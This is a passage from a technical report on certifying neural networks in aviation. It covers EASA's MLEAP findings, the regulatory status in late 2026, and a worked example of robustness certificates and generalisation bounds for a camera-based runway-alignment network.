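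The team showed that formal methods could help verify the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, while statistical methods supported the work on data quality. It concluded that the tools need further development to handle larger networks and networks with many inputs. The demonstration is evidence that the methods work on an industrial problem, but a bearing estimator for maintenance on the ground is much easier to verify than a camera system that steers an aircraft.

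The second project, MLEAP, ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with about €1.5 million from the EU. It studied speech recognition for air traffic control, the damage-inspection system and a collision-avoidance system for drones. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP* that the robustness and stability properties that can be verified are mostly local, though some global verification is possible for systems with few inputs.

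They rate the methods for different tasks as follows:

| Task | Statistical methods | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained model | Suitable | Suitable |
| Stability of the model in service | Suitable | Suitable |
| Exploring corner cases | Suitable | Possible in combination with statistical methods |
| Reachability | Not suitable | Suitable |
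| Large problems | Possible through sampling | Possible, but only locally |

The ratings are the consortium's judgement before its experiments, not measured success rates. One of its three members, Numalis, sells a formal verification tool and edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series, so it has an interest in the methods' adoption. The consortium nevertheless reported that most tools were still academic and that few could handle large problems, and it recommended combining several kinds of method.

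MLEAP also tested generalisation bounds, which put an upper limit on the difference between a network's performance in development and in operation. The bounds were informative for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep ones. EASA asks for such bounds in LM-04 and for a check of them in LM-14. An applicant who has local robustness certificates needs some such bound to draw conclusions about inputs between the certified ones.

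### Rules and standards in late 2026

Issue 2 remains the latest final version of the concept paper. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, including operations with no human user present.

EASA has also begun to turn the guidance into rules. In November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The specifications respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15, in that section, requires an appropriate level of robustness but sets no numerical threshold. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general specifications to each area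 of aviation.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described both NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 as proposals. An applicant can use them to see what EASA is likely to ask for, but shouldn't present compliance with them as an approval.

The European standards committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which works on standards for the AI Act, collaborated on Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029. Following Part 2 does not by itself make a system compliant with the Act, because compliance also involves matters such as data and human oversight, which a robustness proof doesn't address.

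Industry is writing its own process standard through a joint group of SAE and EUROCAE, organisations that develop aerospace standards. The document is called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. In 2024, EASA listed the group's standard as work in progress and expected to use such standards to complete its means of compliance. An applicant should confirm the document's status with SAE or EUROCAE before relying on a draft.

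The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is considering a different approach, based on three "overarching properties". Intent means the specified behaviour is what the users need. Correctness means the product behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything in the product beyond the required behaviour does no unacceptable harm. Applicants would have to argue that their product has all three. A local certificate would fit best as evidence for correctness, if the specification limits how much noise may change the output.

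### A network that aligns an aircraft with the runway

The FAA-sponsored report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) works through such an argument for a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway centre line after touchdown. The report does not represent FAA policy. Three cameras each feed a separate neural network, which estimates the aircraft's heading and its sideways distance from the centre line. A flight management system combines the estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. A failure could be catastrophic, so the system has design assurance level A, the strictest.

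The network is unusually small, because its creators wanted to analyse it with a verifier. It takes an 8 × 16 greyscale image and has 32 hidden units. The preparation of each image ends with three steps:

1. Reduce the picture to 128 × 256 greyscale pixels.
2. Split it into 128 boxes of 16 × 16 pixels, and replace each box with the average of its 16 brightest pixels.
3. Shift all 128 values so that their average is 0.5.

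Paul and colleagues don't compute certificates for this network, but it is a convenient example of what one would contribute. Suppose the applicant wants to prove that camera noise can't move the estimated distance d by more than 0.5 metres:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, |d(x′) − d(x)| ≤ 0.5.

This is most naturally a sensitivity criterion in ISO/IEC's terms, because it sets a threshold on a numerical output. In EASA's terms, it is evidence of stability under LM-12.

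Suppose measurements show that noise changes each greyscale pixel by at most 4/255. Averaging the brightest pixels can't enlarge this change, but the shift in step 3 can nearly double it. If one box rises by 4/255 and the other 127 fall by 4/255, the average falls by 3.94/255, and the shift raises the first box by that amount as well, for a total change of 7.94/255. The verifier therefore has to use a radius of about 8/255 at the network's input to cover 4/255 in the greyscale picture.

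If every pixel brightens equally and none reaches pure white, the shift in step 3 cancels the change, so the network's estimates stay exactly the same, which can be proved without a verifier.

The certified change of 0.5 metres comes on top of any error in the original estimate. If the safety assessment allows an error of 3 metres, the estimate for the test image may be off by at most 2.5 metres. But the network's mean squared error on night images, summed over both outputs, was 15.7, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in other conditions. If nearly all of that came from the distance, the typical error at night would be about 4 metres. A certificate around an image with that error would prove that the error stays above the allowed 3 metres.

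Suppose the ODD has four lighting conditions, 20 intervals of sideways distance and 12 of heading. Including one image for every combination takes 960 images. Each certificate covers only a small ball around one image, so the applicant also needs a statistical argument about the images outside those balls.

EASA's paper gives a generalisation bound based on the VC dimension, a measure of how complex a family of models is. With n training images and a VC dimension of D, the gap between training and operational error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, below

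√((D·ln(2n/D) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The network has about 2,300 parameters and was trained on 179,327 images. Even if D is no larger than 2,300, the bound for the share of unacceptable estimates is about 25 percentage points with δ = 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, an independent test set of 26,396 images, the number available here, would give a bound of less than one percentage point. But these images come from one simulated runway, at one frame per second, so they are neither independent nor representative of other airports. EASA would ideally want test data from real operations, supplemented by synthetic data.

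**Adverse conditions.** Paul and colleagues list robustness failure as one way the network could produce incorrect steering data, and give noise, tilt and stretching as examples. The certificate covers only the noise. A certificate for small camera rotations could cover tilt, but fog, snow and glare would need tests under LM-13. Step 2 makes the network vulnerable to glare because a reflection that fills just 16 of the 256 pixels in a box turns the whole box white.

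The table lists what the applicant would have to submit with the certificates.

| Objective | What the certificates contribute | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | A precise stability metric | Noise measurements, and an error limit from the safety assessment |
| LM-12 | Proof of stability around each certified image | Coverage of the ODD, and a statistical argument for other images |
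| LM-13 | Proof against small attacks within the ball | Tests in fog, snow and glare, with inputs from outside the ODD and with larger attacks |
| LM-04, LM-14 | A certified share of the test images | Independent, representative test images, and a bound for new ones |
| IMP-06, IMP-09 | A property that the flight software must preserve | A proof that includes rounding on the flight hardware |

Certifying every image during landing and discarding those that fail wouldn't remove the need for this evidence. Paul and colleagues rate the loss of steering data from all three cameras as catastrophic, the same rating they give misleading data. Fog or darkness could affect all three cameras at once and make every check fail. So the applicant would have to show that the aircraft can stay on the runway without the network.
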